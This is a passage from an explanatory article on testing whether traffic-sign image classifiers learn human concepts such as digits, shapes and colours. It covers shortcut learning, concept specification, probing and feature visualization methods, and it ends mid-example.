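# Checking whether an image classifier has learned human concepts with deep visualization and concept embedding analysis

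## What accuracy leaves unknown about a traffic-sign classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one class from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks. A training procedure, not a programmer, adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels people gave to a large set of example images. Developers usually judge the network by its accuracy, the share of images it classifies correctly in a test set not used in training.

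Traffic-sign classifiers have been very accurate for more than a decade. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) reported in *Man vs. Computer* that a committee of neural networks correctly labelled 99.47% of the speed-limit signs in a test set, while the best human participant reached 98.32%. German speed-limit signs share a white disc and a red ring, so only the number distinguishes a limit of 30 from a limit of 80. But the score does not establish that the networks respond to the digits. They could respond to something that accompanies the digits in those photographs, such as the type of road behind the sign. The score would be the same as long as that feature was present, but it may be absent on other roads.

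The photographs come from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). Stallkamp and colleagues cut them from about ten hours of video, which they filmed from a moving car in daytime in March, October and November 2010. The benchmark has 51,840 images in 43 classes, and about a third of the images show speed limits. Each of the more than 1,700 physical signs has 30 images, taken as the car approached, so the same sign appears small and coarse in one image and large and blurred in another.

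### From pixels to a class score

The winning committee came from the Swiss research institute IDSIA. Following a single "30" sign through one of its networks shows what there is to inspect. The program first crops the image to the sign and scales it to 48×48 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the input consists of three grids of numbers.

A network is a sequence of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. A convolutional layer does this with small filters. One filter in the first layer is a window of 7×7 weights for each of the three colour grids, 147 weights in all. The network slides the window across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function:

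$$a_k(i,j)=\sigma\Big(b_k+\sum_{c,u,v} w_k(c,u,v)\,x_c(i+u,\,j+v)\Big)$$

Here $x_c$ is colour grid $c$, $w_k$ holds the weights of filter $k$, $b_k$ is the constant and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. If a filter has positive weights on one side of its window and negative weights on the other, its output is high wherever the image has an edge in that orientation. The window fits into the image at 42×42 positions, which gives a 42×42 grid of values called an activation map. A filter and its map together form a channel, and the first layer has 100 channels. "Unit" can mean either a whole channel or a single value in a layer, which is also called a neuron.

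A pooling layer then shrinks each map by keeping only the largest value in every 2×2 block. Two more rounds of convolution and pooling follow, then two fully connected layers, in which every value depends on all values in the previous layer.

| Layer | Channels or values | Grid | Pixels behind one position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 48×48 | 1×1 |
| Convolution, 7×7 | 100 | 42×42 | 7×7 |
| Pooling | 100 | 21×21 | 8×8 |
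| Convolution, 4×4 | 150 | 18×18 | 14×14 |
| Pooling | 150 | 9×9 | 16×16 |
| Convolution, 4×4 | 250 | 6×6 | 28×28 |
| Pooling | 250 | 3×3 | 32×32 |
| Fully connected | 300 | none | whole image |
| Fully connected | 43 | none | whole image |

The last column follows from the window sizes. A value in the first convolutional layer can depend on an edge but never on a whole numeral, because a numeral does not fit into 7×7 pixels.

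A layer's values can also serve as coordinates. The 300 values of the first fully connected layer place the "30" sign at one point in a 300-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. In a convolutional layer, each grid position gives its own point, so the last convolution turns one sign into 36 points in a 250-dimensional space.

The final layer takes the 300 values as a vector $h$ and computes a score, or logit, for each of the 43 classes: $z_m = w_m\cdot h + b_m$. The network predicts the class with the highest logit.

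A gradient is the list of rates at which one number changes when each of many other numbers changes slightly. Training computes the gradient of the error with respect to the weights and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the error. After training, we can also compute the gradient of the logit for "30" with respect to the pixels, or to the activations in a chosen layer, to find how fast the logit would change with each one.

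Nothing in this arithmetic reserves a channel for digits. Training strengthens whatever lowers the error on the example images.

### Shortcuts that the test set shares

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. Its medical example is a pneumonia classifier from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley et al., 2018), a study that used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to test how well networks generalized from one hospital system to another. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the classifier did well on scans from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token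 visible on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common in some hospitals than in others, the classifier could predict it reasonably well from the hospital, using little information from the lungs.

The ordinary test could not expose this because developers split one collection at random into training and test images. Both sets follow the same distribution, so whatever accompanies a sign in training also tends to accompany it in the test. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with drawings of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. A classifier can solve the task by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) or by location, and a test from the same distribution cannot show which rule it uses. Their simple network scored very well on such a test, but it fell to random guessing on images where the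 corner no longer indicated the object, which showed that it had relied on location.

The same reasoning applies to speed limits. Suppose that each limit in a collection of photographs usually appears with its own companion feature, and that the companion is the wrong one in only 0.5% of the test images. A rule that ignores the digits and uses only the companion then scores 99.5%, about what the IDSIA committee scored. Only images in which the digits and companion do not match can show which rule the classifier uses, and a random split contains few or none of them.

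Stallkamp and colleagues put all GTSRB images of a physical sign into the same subset, so a network cannot score well by remembering individual signs. But the test images still come from the same drives as the training images, with the same camera and in the same months. Motion blur might therefore correlate with the speed limit on a sign, since low limits, as Stallkamp and colleagues mention, tend to occur in slow traffic, and the speed of the car affects the blur. The accuracy figure does not show whether a network uses this correlation. More generally, Delzer and Bender (2026) observe in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that validation and test splits often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) states that models trained on such data *may*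 rely on unintended features, so each model has to be checked.

A heatmap colours the pixels of one image by their influence on the output. It can mark the area of the digits as important in that image, but Schwalbe explains in *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) that a heatmap is a local explanation and gives no insight into how the network encodes anything internally. Heatmaps can also look alike for models that behave differently. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) reports that heatmaps overlapped foreground objects to a similar degree across models whose measured sensitivity to the foreground differed widely.

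Two families of methods check the network as a whole. Deep visualization produces images that strongly activate a chosen unit, direction or class score, mainly by changing an input image step by step along the gradient. People then have to recognise what the images show. Concept embedding analysis starts with a property that people have named and labelled, and searches for a direction in activation space that represents it. This search usually uses a probe, a simple model that predicts the property from a layer's activations.

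Shortcuts can mislead these checks too. *How visual concepts help to understand an AI's decision*, an article from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes a model that predicts named features of birds. The model still predicted features of the bill with high confidence after the researchers removed the bill, or even the whole head, from the picture. Test accuracy usually doesn't reveal this fault either.

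### Five claims, and the gaps between them

Suppose an engineer wants to argue that a classifier recognises "30" signs by their digits, and that this makes it safer. The argument contains five separate claims, here for the digit 3:

1. The concept is well specified. People can decide which images contain the digit 3, and they agree.
2. A picture suggests the concept. An image that strongly activates some part of the network looks to people like a 3.
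3. A probe decodes the concept. It predicts the presence of a 3 from a layer's activations better than suitable controls allow.
4. The classifier uses the concept. A change to the internal representation of the 3 changes the output.
5. The use supports a safety claim. It strengthens a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe in a stated context.

Evidence for one of these is easily taken as evidence for the next. Each step can fail.

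A network can classify traffic signs accurately without access to a clearly defined concept such as "red border". Fraunhofer IKS includes colour, along with shape and symbols, among the concepts one could define for traffic signs. Yet one network in the GTSRB competition, by Pierre Sermanet and Yann LeCun, labelled 98.31% of the test images correctly with only 32×32-pixel greyscale images as input. Any picture optimised for that network is also grey, so it cannot show a red border.

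**A visualization can suggest a concept that a probe cannot decode.** A visualization of a channel in the 14×14-pixel layer might show two curves, one above the other and open to the left. Most people would interpret this contour as a 3, but the right half of an 8 has the same outline, so the channel may respond to "80" signs as strongly as to "30" signs. If no other channel in that layer responds to the closed left side of the 8, a probe cannot tell the two digits apart.

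A concept can be decodable from a network that does not base its decisions on it. In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) made a copy of the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB in which the colour of a 5×5-pixel patch at the left of each image gives away the class. They trained five network architectures on the copy and tested them on the original signs, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms. A vision transformer (an architecture that processes an image as a set of small tiles) scored 0.132, against 0.917 after training on ordinary signs. ResNet-8, a small residual network, scored 0.296, against 0.831. Yet in all five architectures, probes predicted every tested shape and colour with an F1 score of at least 0.97.

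The collapse shows that a network may be unable to classify signs without the patch even when concepts can be decoded from it almost perfectly. It does not prove that shape and colour had no influence, since a network might use them to narrow the choice and the patch to settle it. One architecture, M3, was trained with the same patches and still scored 0.989 on the original signs, so the data alone did not determine which rule a network learned. In VGG-16, the "30" symbol was easier to decode from the networks that did worse on original signs, even though the task requires that concept. Probes for the symbol scored 0.843 after training with patches and 0.384 after ordinary training, while the networks scored 0.689 and 0.880 respectively on original signs.

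**A classifier can use a human concept and still be unsafe.** The IDSIA committee made roughly 68 errors on the 12,630 images of the GTSRB test set, and more than 15% of them came from a single physical sign, a yellow diamond that grants right of way. Stallkamp and colleagues found that the committee failed on about half the images of that sign, the ones so overexposed that the yellow centre had mostly disappeared. The committee most likely relied on the yellow, although this is inferred from inspecting the errors, and nobody altered the colour to test it. Yellow is a property of the sign, unlike a patch in the margin, so a concept check would count reliance on it as a success. The committee still failed in strong light, where people have no trouble with this sign because they can go by its shape.

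## What a human-meaningful concept is and how it is specified

To check whether a classifier has learned "the digit 3", someone must first decide what counts as an image containing a 3. Schwalbe defines a semantic concept as "a notion that can be described using natural language". She is interested in concepts that people can attach as extra labels to an image or a patch of it. The relevant concepts depend on the task. For example, "round" helps to describe a German speed-limit sign but not an American one, which is rectangular.

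Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, quote another definition, by Poeta and colleagues, that restricts concepts to features that matter for the model's decisions. This definition is awkward for testing a classifier, because a digit that the network ignored would not be a concept, and "the classifier uses this concept" would be true by definition. Schwalbe's definition leaves open whether the classifier uses a concept. Lee and colleagues also take the natural-language definition as their default, but they point out that research on symbolic AI treats a concept as a logical predicate with fixed relations to other predicates. For example, a head is part of a person, so the presence of a head should imply the presence of a person.

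### Kinds of concept and forms of label

Schwalbe lists the usual kinds of concept. Some describe the whole image, such as a rainy scene or high contrast. Others name an object (a person) or a part of one (a head). The rest describe an object's material (wooden), texture (striped) or colour (green). In a photograph of a road, "motorway" is a scene, a traffic sign is an object, and the sign's red border and digit 3 are parts. Shape is not listed as a separate kind, although traffic signs depend heavily on it.

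Labels also come in several formats. The simplest is a yes or no for the whole image, such as whether it contains a 3. A region mask marks the pixels that belong to the 3. A multi-valued label picks one of several values, such as round, triangular, square or octagonal. A continuous label is a number. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) give "digit" as an example of a concept with several categories and "red intensity" as a continuous one.

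The format of a concept's labels limits what a later check can establish. A yes/no label does not show where in the image the concept is, so anything else that appears in the same photographs fits the label equally well. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) point out in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* that, when a classifier is trained to predict concepts from such labels, it is not evident whether its output rests on the concepts or on other features of the image. They also found that a high correlation between two concepts raises the risk that the model cannot distinguish them. A mask helps separate a concept from things elsewhere in the image, such as the road behind a sign, but not from features in the same place, such as the colour and shape of the sign itself.

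A specification should also state whether the label describes the sign or the image. The overexposed priority-road signs on which the IDSIA committee failed are yellow, but their photographs contain hardly any yellow. If annotators derive the labels from the sign's class, these images are labeled yellow, and a probe output of "not yellow" is scored as an error even though it matches the pixels.

### Classes, units and statistical factors

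A classifier's class labels also name concepts, as Schwalbe notes, but the interesting concepts are usually missing from the network's output. A GTSRB classifier outputs "speed limit 30", for example, but not "contains a 3". These concepts differ because a sign reading "130" also contains a 3, but GTSRB has no such sign. Three of its classes have "3.5 metric tons" in their names, but those signs show vehicles without a number. In GTSRB, an image therefore contains a 3 exactly when it belongs to the class "30", and the digits 5, 6 and 7 each correspond to a single class in the same way. A probe that predicts "contains a 3" perfectly on GTSRB images may only have recovered the class.

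A unit's weights define it, whether or not anyone has a word for what it responds to. Units and concepts need not match one to one. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, describes earlier work on a residual network. Researchers could link as many as 37 units to the concept "airplane", but only about a quarter of the concepts in their dataset matched any unit.

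Statistical methods can also search data for its main factors of variation, the few independent quantities that account for most of the differences between images. Schwalbe distinguishes these factors from concepts because they may not have a human meaning. In GTSRB, one factor might combine a sign's size, sharpness and position in a way that no ordinary word covers. Human concepts are also often not independent of each other. For example, every triangular sign in GTSRB has a red border.

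### The 43 concepts of the traffic-sign benchmark

The concept list for GTSRB originated in *Dependency Decomposition and a Reject Option for Explainable Models* (Kronenberger and Haselhoff, 2020), which described signs by main and border colour, shape, numbers and 13 symbols. The list contained no arrows, so the eight round blue signs that tell drivers which way to go all had the same description. *Towards Engineered Safe AI with Modular Concept Models* (Heidemann, Kurzidem and colleagues) extended the list to 43 concepts, the same as the number of classes, for a classifier that predicts concepts first and derives the class from them.

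| Group | Concepts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Main colour | white, red, blue, yellow | 4 |
| Border colour | white, red | 2 |
| Shape | round, triangular, square, octagonal | 4 |
| Number | 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 8 |
| Symbol | car, truck, STOP, animal, ice, children, pedestrian, construction site, attention, traffic lights, bicycle, narrow point, uneven, diagonal stripes, right of way, horizontal bar, left curve, right curve, double curve and six kinds of arrow | 25 |

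The digits 4 and 9 are missing because no sign in the benchmark shows them. A sign has only one shape, but it can have several digits or symbols. For example, a "120" sign is round and white with a red border, and contains the digits 0, 1 and 2.

Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation*, arrange 43 concepts in the same five groups and define the description formally. Each concept is a variable that equals 1 if it is associated with the image and 0 otherwise, and the concatenated groups form one binary vector. They want such descriptions to narrow what they call the semantic gap, the difference between what people intend a system to do and the explicit specification used to build it. For example, "white, triangular, with a construction-site symbol" describes what makes an image a roadwork sign in more detail than the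 class label "roadwork" does.

Other vocabularies divide signs differently. *Accelerating Road Sign Ground Truth Construction with Knowledge Graph and Machine Learning* (2020) describes a vocabulary that separates the shape of the plate from the shapes printed on it, and the foreground colour from the background and border colours. The GTSRB list doesn't include foreground colour, so it uses "car" for both the red car and the black car on a no-passing sign.

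### How distances between classes expose a poor specification

Costa de Araujo and colleagues state that each sign has a unique set of concepts. This is necessary, but it is a low bar. The Hamming distance between two binary vectors is the number of entries in which they differ:

$$d(a,b)=\sum_i |a_i-b_i|$$

Two classes at distance 0 have the same description. At distance 1, a single wrong concept turns one class into the other.

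Heidemann and colleagues computed these distances for the 16 triangular classes. The yield sign is a white triangle with a red border and no symbol. Nearly all warning signs have the same color, shape and border plus one symbol, so yield is at distance 1 from 14 of the 15 other triangular classes. The exception is "children crossing", at distance 2, evidently because it counts as showing both children and a pedestrian. If the program misses the symbol on a roadwork sign, the remaining description fits yield exactly.

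People rarely confuse the two, because the yield triangle points downwards. Heidemann and colleagues therefore replaced "triangular" with two concepts:

| Concept | Yield | Roadwork |
|---|---|---|
| Main colour white | 1 | 1 |
| Border colour red | 1 | 1 |
| Triangle pointing up | 0 | 1 |
| Triangle pointing down | 1 | 0 |
| Construction site | 0 | 1 |

The distance between yield and roadwork is now 3, because the split replaced one entry on which they agreed with two on which they differ. If the program now misses the construction-site symbol, the description differs from roadwork in one entry and from yield in two. It also differs from most other warning signs in one entry, so the program still cannot determine which warning sign it is, but yield is a worse match than any of these.

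Heidemann and colleagues tested the effect of splitting the triangle concept without training an image classifier. They flipped small shares of the correct concept labels at random and derived the class from the altered labels. With a single triangle concept, accuracy for the yield class fell noticeably faster than for other classes as the errors increased. After the split, accuracy for yield fell much less, and the results for the other classes hardly changed.

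They concentrated on triangular signs because most of the pairs at distance 1 are among them. A more worrying pair is among the speed limits. A "20" sign has the digits 2 and 0, and a "120" sign has 1, 2 and 0, so falsely detecting a 1 turns a limit of 20 into a limit of 120. As with the triangle, the obvious fix is to add concepts, here "two digits" and "three digits", which raises the distance from 1 to 3. But a larger Hamming distance only protects against errors that occur independently. If the detector for "three digits" actually responds to the 1, it will fail on the same images as the detector for "1", and the extra distance will give no protection. GTSRB can't be used to rule this out.

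### Three digits or a 1?

The concept list records which digits occur on a sign, but not how many times each one occurs. Signs reading "10", "100" and "110" would therefore all have the same description.

The class table also shows why GTSRB images cannot separate the number of digits on a sign from the presence of a 1. The nine classes with numbers are the eight speed limits and the end of the 80 limit. Only "100" and "120" have three digits, and they are also the only ones that contain a 1, so a perfect detector for either property would also score perfectly on the other. Similarly, all nine classes contain a 0, so the images cannot separate "contains a 0" from "has a number on it".

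Barbiero and colleagues define a concept as a set of sentences $T$ paired with a set of objects $M$, where $M$ contains all objects of which every sentence in $T$ is true, and $T$ contains all sentences true of every object in $M$. Under this definition, sentences with different meanings can specify the same concept if they are true of the same objects. Among the GTSRB signs, for example, "contains a 1" and "has three digits" are both true of only "100" and "120", so starting from either sentence gives the same concept.

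Synthetic signs can separate the names:

| | Two digits | Three digits |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a 1 | "10" (synthetic) | "100", "120" |
| Contains no 1 | "20" to "80" | "200" (synthetic) |

Testing with "10" alone would distinguish a detector that depends only on the 1 from one that depends only on the number of digits. It would not reveal a mixed rule, such as "contains a 1 and is wide", which correctly predicts whether there are three digits on every real sign and on "10". Testing with "200" reveals that rule, because the rule fails on a sign with three digits and no 1.

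The test also needs to control for width. Three digits of normal size take up more room than two, so a detector that responds to "200" might be measuring the width of the inscription. An inscription of $n$ digits, each with a space of width $p$, has a total width of $W=np$. Keeping $W$ fixed makes the three digits narrower, and a detector could respond to that instead. Keeping $p$ fixed brings back the difference in total width. The test therefore needs images with constant $W$, on which a detector of wide inscriptions fails, and images with constant $p$, on which a detector of narrow digits fails. A detector of digit count should pass on both.

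Colour and shape can be confused in the same way. Kronenberger and Haselhoff noticed that the priority-road sign is the only square sign in GTSRB and the only one that is mainly yellow, which the class list of Heidemann and colleagues confirms. They generated square signs in other colours to stop their attribute classifiers from learning the wrong property. Synthetic signs made up about 39% of their dataset. Yellow signs in other shapes would serve the same purpose as "200" does for digits.

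Stop signs are another case, since no other sign is octagonal or bears the word STOP. Dankworth and colleagues give "red and octagonal implies stop sign" as an example of a rule that a classifier should respect. If a probe for "octagonal" has learned to detect the lettering, using it to test that rule checks for the lettering rather than the shape.

The examples of a concept always share some other property too. The signs "10", "100" and "120" all begin with a 1, so someone who wants to exclude that property also needs a sign reading "21". Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, gives the general reason: a set of examples is only part of what falls under a concept, so it does not fix the concept's meaning. He recommends synthetic datasets because they give more, though not complete, control over the meaning.

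### Does a network that sorts correctly have the concept?

If a detector inside the network passes all these tests, it responds to every sign that contains a 1, real or synthetic, and to no other sign. Philosophers disagree about whether the network then has the concept or whether the people who read the results have supplied it.

Much of the case for saying that a network has concepts rests on how we attribute concepts to people. Freiesleben describes having a concept partly as being able to decide, fairly competently, whether it applies to an object. We say a child has learned addition when she correctly solves problems she has not met before, without inspecting her brain. This ability comes in degrees, since the same child may fail with negative numbers. Räz also ties concepts to abilities and does not require consciousness or mental states. He separates a concept's extension, the things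 that fall under it, from its meaning, which includes relations to other concepts, such as that a cat is an animal and usually has four legs. On his account, a network's activation patterns show that it has the extension. He sees evidence that networks learn some of the relations as well. For example, one network trained only to label scenes such as airfields and hangars developed a unit that responded to airplanes.

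Yet Räz also gives one of the main arguments for the other side. When a person looks at the highlighted region and says "airplane", the unit may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Both descriptions fit the images, and the observer chooses "airplane". This is a version of what the philosopher W. V. O. Quine called the indeterminacy of reference. Florian Boge, whose position Freiesleben summarises, goes further and argues that networks develop only "functional concept proxies". A proxy functions like a concept in certain contexts without capturing its meaning or its relations to other concepts. For example, a sign classifier's proxy for 3 could determine the speed limit without being connected to the fact that 3 is less than 5, or to a 3 on a house.

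*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) lists the belief that networks accidentally learn human concepts among the field's misconceptions. It cites research on adversarial examples (images with slight changes that mislead a network) as a sign that networks use features that people ignore. This argument is weaker than the word "misconception" suggests, because a network can use such features alongside human ones. Freiesleben, who is sceptical himself, thinks networks probably learn some of both.

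A defender of the ability view can answer the tube example by testing more cases, such as airplanes without visible windows and tubes that are not airplanes. The tests can also cover abilities other than sorting. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) derived tests from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory of concepts, which treats concepts as symbols that combine into larger structures. On a simple visual task, the networks passed the tests of whether concepts were grounded, modular and reusable. It remained unclear whether the internal representations also caused the networks' behaviour.

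Freiesleben makes that causal question part of his definition. A part of a model represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and if removing or altering it changes what the concept contributes to the prediction. Probes could still read shape and colour from the networks that Dankworth and colleagues trained with telltale patches. On Räz's account, the activation patterns are evidence that these networks had the extension of "triangular", but by Freiesleben's definition it is still unknown whether they represented the concept, because the probes did not alter anything in the networks.

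An engineer does not have to settle the dispute, but has to avoid claiming more than the tests support. "This detector responded to the 1 on these kinds of sign, and not to the number of digits or the width of the inscription" is a claim about an ability, and both sides can accept it. "The network knows the digit 1" leads readers to expect the right response to a sign reading "110" or "130", which may not have been tested, and whoever chose that name for the concept has to justify the expectation.

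## Deep visualization and what its pictures establish

Deep visualization, also called feature visualization, is one way to look for a detector for the digit 3 in a trained network. The network's channels are unlabeled, so an engineer has to find the detector before testing it. For a traffic-sign classifier, the engineer might generate the image that raises the score for "30" the most and look for a 3 in it.

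### Drawing by gradient ascent

The standard method is activation maximization. Training adjusts the weights to suit the images, and activation maximization adjusts an image to suit the weights. Let $a(x)$ be the activation of the chosen part for image $x$, and let $R(x)$ be a penalty that is high when $x$ looks unnatural. The program searches for

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\,\big[a(x)-\lambda R(x)\big]$$

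where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. It proceeds as follows:

1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Run the image through the network and compute the gradient of the objective with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move each pixel value a small step $\eta$ along the gradient: $x \leftarrow x+\eta\,\nabla_x[a(x)-\lambda R(x)]$.
4. Regularise further if necessary, for instance by blurring the image slightly or shifting it at random.
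5. Repeat from step 2.

Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, use 1,000 repetitions. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, use 2,560.

A first-layer channel's activation at one position is a weighted sum of 147 pixel values, passed through an increasing function, so the gradient points in the same direction for every image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and there is no penalty, the program ends with a 1 wherever the weight is positive and a 0 wherever it is negative, which makes the picture a high-contrast copy of the filter. In deeper layers, the gradient depends on the current image, because the image determines which value in each 2×2 block survives pooling. The objective has many local maxima, so different starting noise can lead to a different picture.

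The target can be a single neuron, the average of a channel over all positions, a direction in activation space or a class output. Visualizing a direction lets engineers look at what a probe has found. For class outputs, Olah and colleagues prefer the logit to the probability, which the network computes from all the logits. The easiest way to raise the probability of a class is often to make the other classes less likely, and in their experience the logit gives better pictures.

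Maximising a single logit can also fail to show what distinguishes one speed limit from another. A red ring and a white disc can raise the logits of all eight limits equally, which helps to separate speed limits from other signs but not from each other. A picture for the "30" logit might therefore show a perfect ring around a barely legible number, even if the network depends on the number to tell 30 from 80. Maximising the difference between those two logits would show more directly what separates them.

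### Why the first pictures look like noise

Without a penalty, the result is usually fine speckle that activates the unit strongly but has no recognizable content. This happens partly because small changes to many values add up. A 48×48 colour image has 6,912 values. If the gradient has an average size of 0.01 and the program moves each value by 0.02 in the favourable direction, the activation rises by about 6,912 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 1.4, although a person would hardly notice the change. Adversarial examples rely on the same effect.

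The network's structure also makes the gradient uneven. In each 2×2 block of a pooling layer, only the largest value receives any gradient. Olah and colleagues think that pooling and convolutions that skip positions cause much of the high-frequency pattern, but they say nobody fully understands it.

Most of the work on visualization since 2009 has gone into suppressing this noise, and each remedy affects what a picture can show.

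A smoothness penalty such as total variation penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels, and blurring the image at every step has a similar effect. Both discourage even the real edges that make up a digit. This matters for traffic signs because motion blur might correlate with the speed limit in GTSRB. If the picture for "30" came out blurred, an engineer could not tell whether the blur came from the classifier or the penalty.

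Jitter shifts the image by a few random pixels before each gradient step, so the program in effect maximises the average activation over many shifted copies. Speckle that depends on exact pixel alignment no longer raises the activation after a shift, while a curve moved by one pixel raises it almost as much as before. Olah and colleagues shift the image by up to 16 pixels and then by up to 8 more, and they also rotate it by up to 5 degrees and rescale it by up to 5%. But jitter also suppresses features tied to a fixed place, such as the telltale patch in Dankworth and colleagues' copy of GTSRB. Strong jitter would move the patch away from where the network responds to it, which could weaken or remove the shortcut in the picture when the engineer needs to see it.

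Frequency-space parameterisation describes the image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine, and the program adjusts the waves' coefficients instead of the pixels. Olah and colleagues scale the coefficients so that fine detail changes more slowly than coarse structure. Without this scaling, ordinary gradient ascent would produce the same sequence of images as adjusting the pixels directly, because a Fourier transform alone only rotates the space of images. The scaling doesn't change the objective's maxima, but the program may reach a different one. MACO, a later method that Zhu and Cangelosi describe, fixes the strength of each wave at a value typical of natural images and adjusts only its phase, which determines where the crests fall.

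With a learned prior, the program adjusts the input of a second network, a generator trained to produce realistic images. These pictures look the most like photographs, but it is unclear which parts come from the classifier and which from the generator. A generator trained on traffic signs might draw a complete "30" sign for a channel that responds only to the ring, because it has never produced a ring without a number.

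Within one method, the exact settings may matter less. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) varied the step size from 0.1 to 0.9 and the weight decay from 0.00001 to 0.01 on three classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The pictures remained broadly stable, and the intended class was easy to recognize in them. This is weak evidence about channels whose meaning nobody knows in advance, because an object is easier to find in a picture when you know which one to look for.

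### Photographs as the simpler alternative

One can also run a set of photographs through the network and keep those that activate the unit most, called dataset examples, instead of drawing an image. They are realistic and need no regulariser, but they contain everything else in the scene. For a channel that responds to red rings, the top photographs would show whole signs with white discs, numbers and sky, and a viewer would have to guess which part mattered. Olah and colleagues argue that optimisation separates the causes of an activation from things that only occur alongside them, because nothing in the process favours drawing a disc that doesn't increase the activation.

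Photographs show variety better than optimised pictures do, because optimisation usually produces one extreme image, whereas a dataset also contains images that activate the unit moderately. Olah and colleagues describe a unit whose optimised picture shows two eyes and downward-curved edges, like the top of a dog's head. When they optimised several pictures at once and rewarded them for differing from each other, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the unit seemed to respond mostly to fur texture. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this and included a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars, so a single picture of a cat would be accurate but very misleading.

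GTSRB has 30 images of every physical sign, so the nine strongest images for a channel could be nine frames of the same sign, all with the same pole, light and dirt. Taking at most one frame per sign would avoid this.

### The dumbbell with an arm

Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced activation maximization in 2009, and Karen Simonyan and colleagues applied it to convolutional image classifiers in 2013. In 2015 several groups, including Jason Yosinski's, used better penalties to make the pictures easier to recognise. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) did so by requiring neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. *Feature Visualization* (2017) combined jitter with optimisation in frequency space.

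*Inceptionism* also contains the best-known case of a picture exposing a confound. The researchers generated images of the class "dumbbell", and every image included a muscular arm attached to the weight. They suggested that perhaps none of the training images showed a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

This is a success for deep visualization, because nobody had listed "arm" as a concept to test, and accuracy on similar photographs would not have revealed that the classifier associated arms with dumbbells. Viewers could spot the arm because it is easy to recognise and clearly not part of a dumbbell. If the associated feature had been a slight blur or a shade of grey, they might have mistaken it for a flaw in the picture.

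The picture suggests that an arm helps to raise the score for "dumbbell", but it does not show how much the arm contributes or whether the network would still recognise a dumbbell lying on the floor. Testing this would require photographs of dumbbells without arms and of arms without dumbbells, and Mordvintsev and colleagues do not report such a test.

### Staying close to real images

Recent methods try to make pictures more readable by using real images as references. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) records the activations of each channel in several layers for a set of reference images, such as training photographs of a class. It then adjusts a new image until its activations have a similar distribution, instead of maximising an activation as earlier methods do. To compare two distributions, it sorts both sets of values, pairs them in order, and averages the squared differences.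 Repeating a feather fifty times would produce far more high activations than a real bird does, so the method discourages the repetitive patterns common in older pictures.

For units inside the network, VITAL also weights activations by their relevance to the chosen unit. In one example, photographs that activate an ear detector also activate channels that respond to the background. The background contributes nothing to the ear detector, so the weighting removes it.

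VITAL's pictures are much easier to recognise than those from MACO or the frequency-space method. ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, assigned 99.9% of VITAL's class pictures to the intended class, compared with 29.4% for MACO and 21.3% for the frequency-space method. CLIP, a separate network that matches images with text, recognised 66.6% of VITAL's pictures, compared with 12.9% of MACO's and 69.1% of real photographs. The 58 participants in a study also rated VITAL's pictures higher and described them more accurately. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that all the methods, including theirs, have trouble with complex spatial arrangements, which is a drawback for traffic signs because the order of the digits matters.

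A VITAL picture can still be recognisable without showing what the classifier relies on. If every reference photograph of a dumbbell includes an arm, the arm affects the activations that VITAL copies, whether or not the network uses it to identify the class. The relevance weighting should reduce this problem, but the method's main version for class pictures doesn't use it. An arm in a VITAL picture is therefore weaker evidence of a shortcut than an arm in a picture generated from noise.

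Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, give up the idea that one image, or the top few, can explain a feature. They look for a whole distribution of images $q$ that activates the feature to a chosen average level and otherwise stays as close as possible to the distribution of natural images $p$. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical. The solution is

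$$q(x)=\frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z}$$

where $s(x)$ is the feature's activation, $\beta$ grows with the required average and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The alternative is a hard cut-off, which keeps every image above a threshold and discards the rest.

A small example shows the difference. Suppose that 90% of natural images do not activate a feature, 9% activate it at level 1 and 1% at level 2. Keeping only the images at level 1 or above gives an average of 1.1. The formula gives the same average when $e^\beta=11$:

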